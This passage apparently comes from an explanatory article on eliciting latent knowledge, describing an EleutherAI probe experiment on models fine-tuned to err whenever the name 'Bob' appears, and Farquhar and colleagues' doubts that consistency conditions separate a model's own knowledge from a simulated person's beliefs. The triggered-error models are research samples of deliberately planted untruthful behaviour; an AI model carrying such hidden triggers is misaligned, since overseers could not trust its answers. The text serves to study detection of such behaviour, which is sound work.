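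Augmentation discourages an encoder from relying on a shortcut by changing the shortcut in one view. Paraphrasing does this for a probe only if the distractor depends on the wording, and Alice's opinion is the same however the question is phrased. EleutherAI added a term to the probe's objective that rewards equal outputs for paraphrases, and tested it on models fine-tuned to make mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared. They trained probes on easy questions without the name and tested them on hard questions with it. The best settings scored 0.648, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.611 for a version without paraphrases or labels and 0.63 for a simple probe trained on labels. EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

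A closer equivalent to colour distortion would be to show each question twice, once with each of Alice's possible opinions, and require the probe to give the same answer both times. This would discourage the probe from learning Alice's opinion, but it requires someone to know already that her opinion is the distractor. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency conditions will not solve the general problem, because a simulated person's beliefs can satisfy the same conditions as the model's own knowledge.
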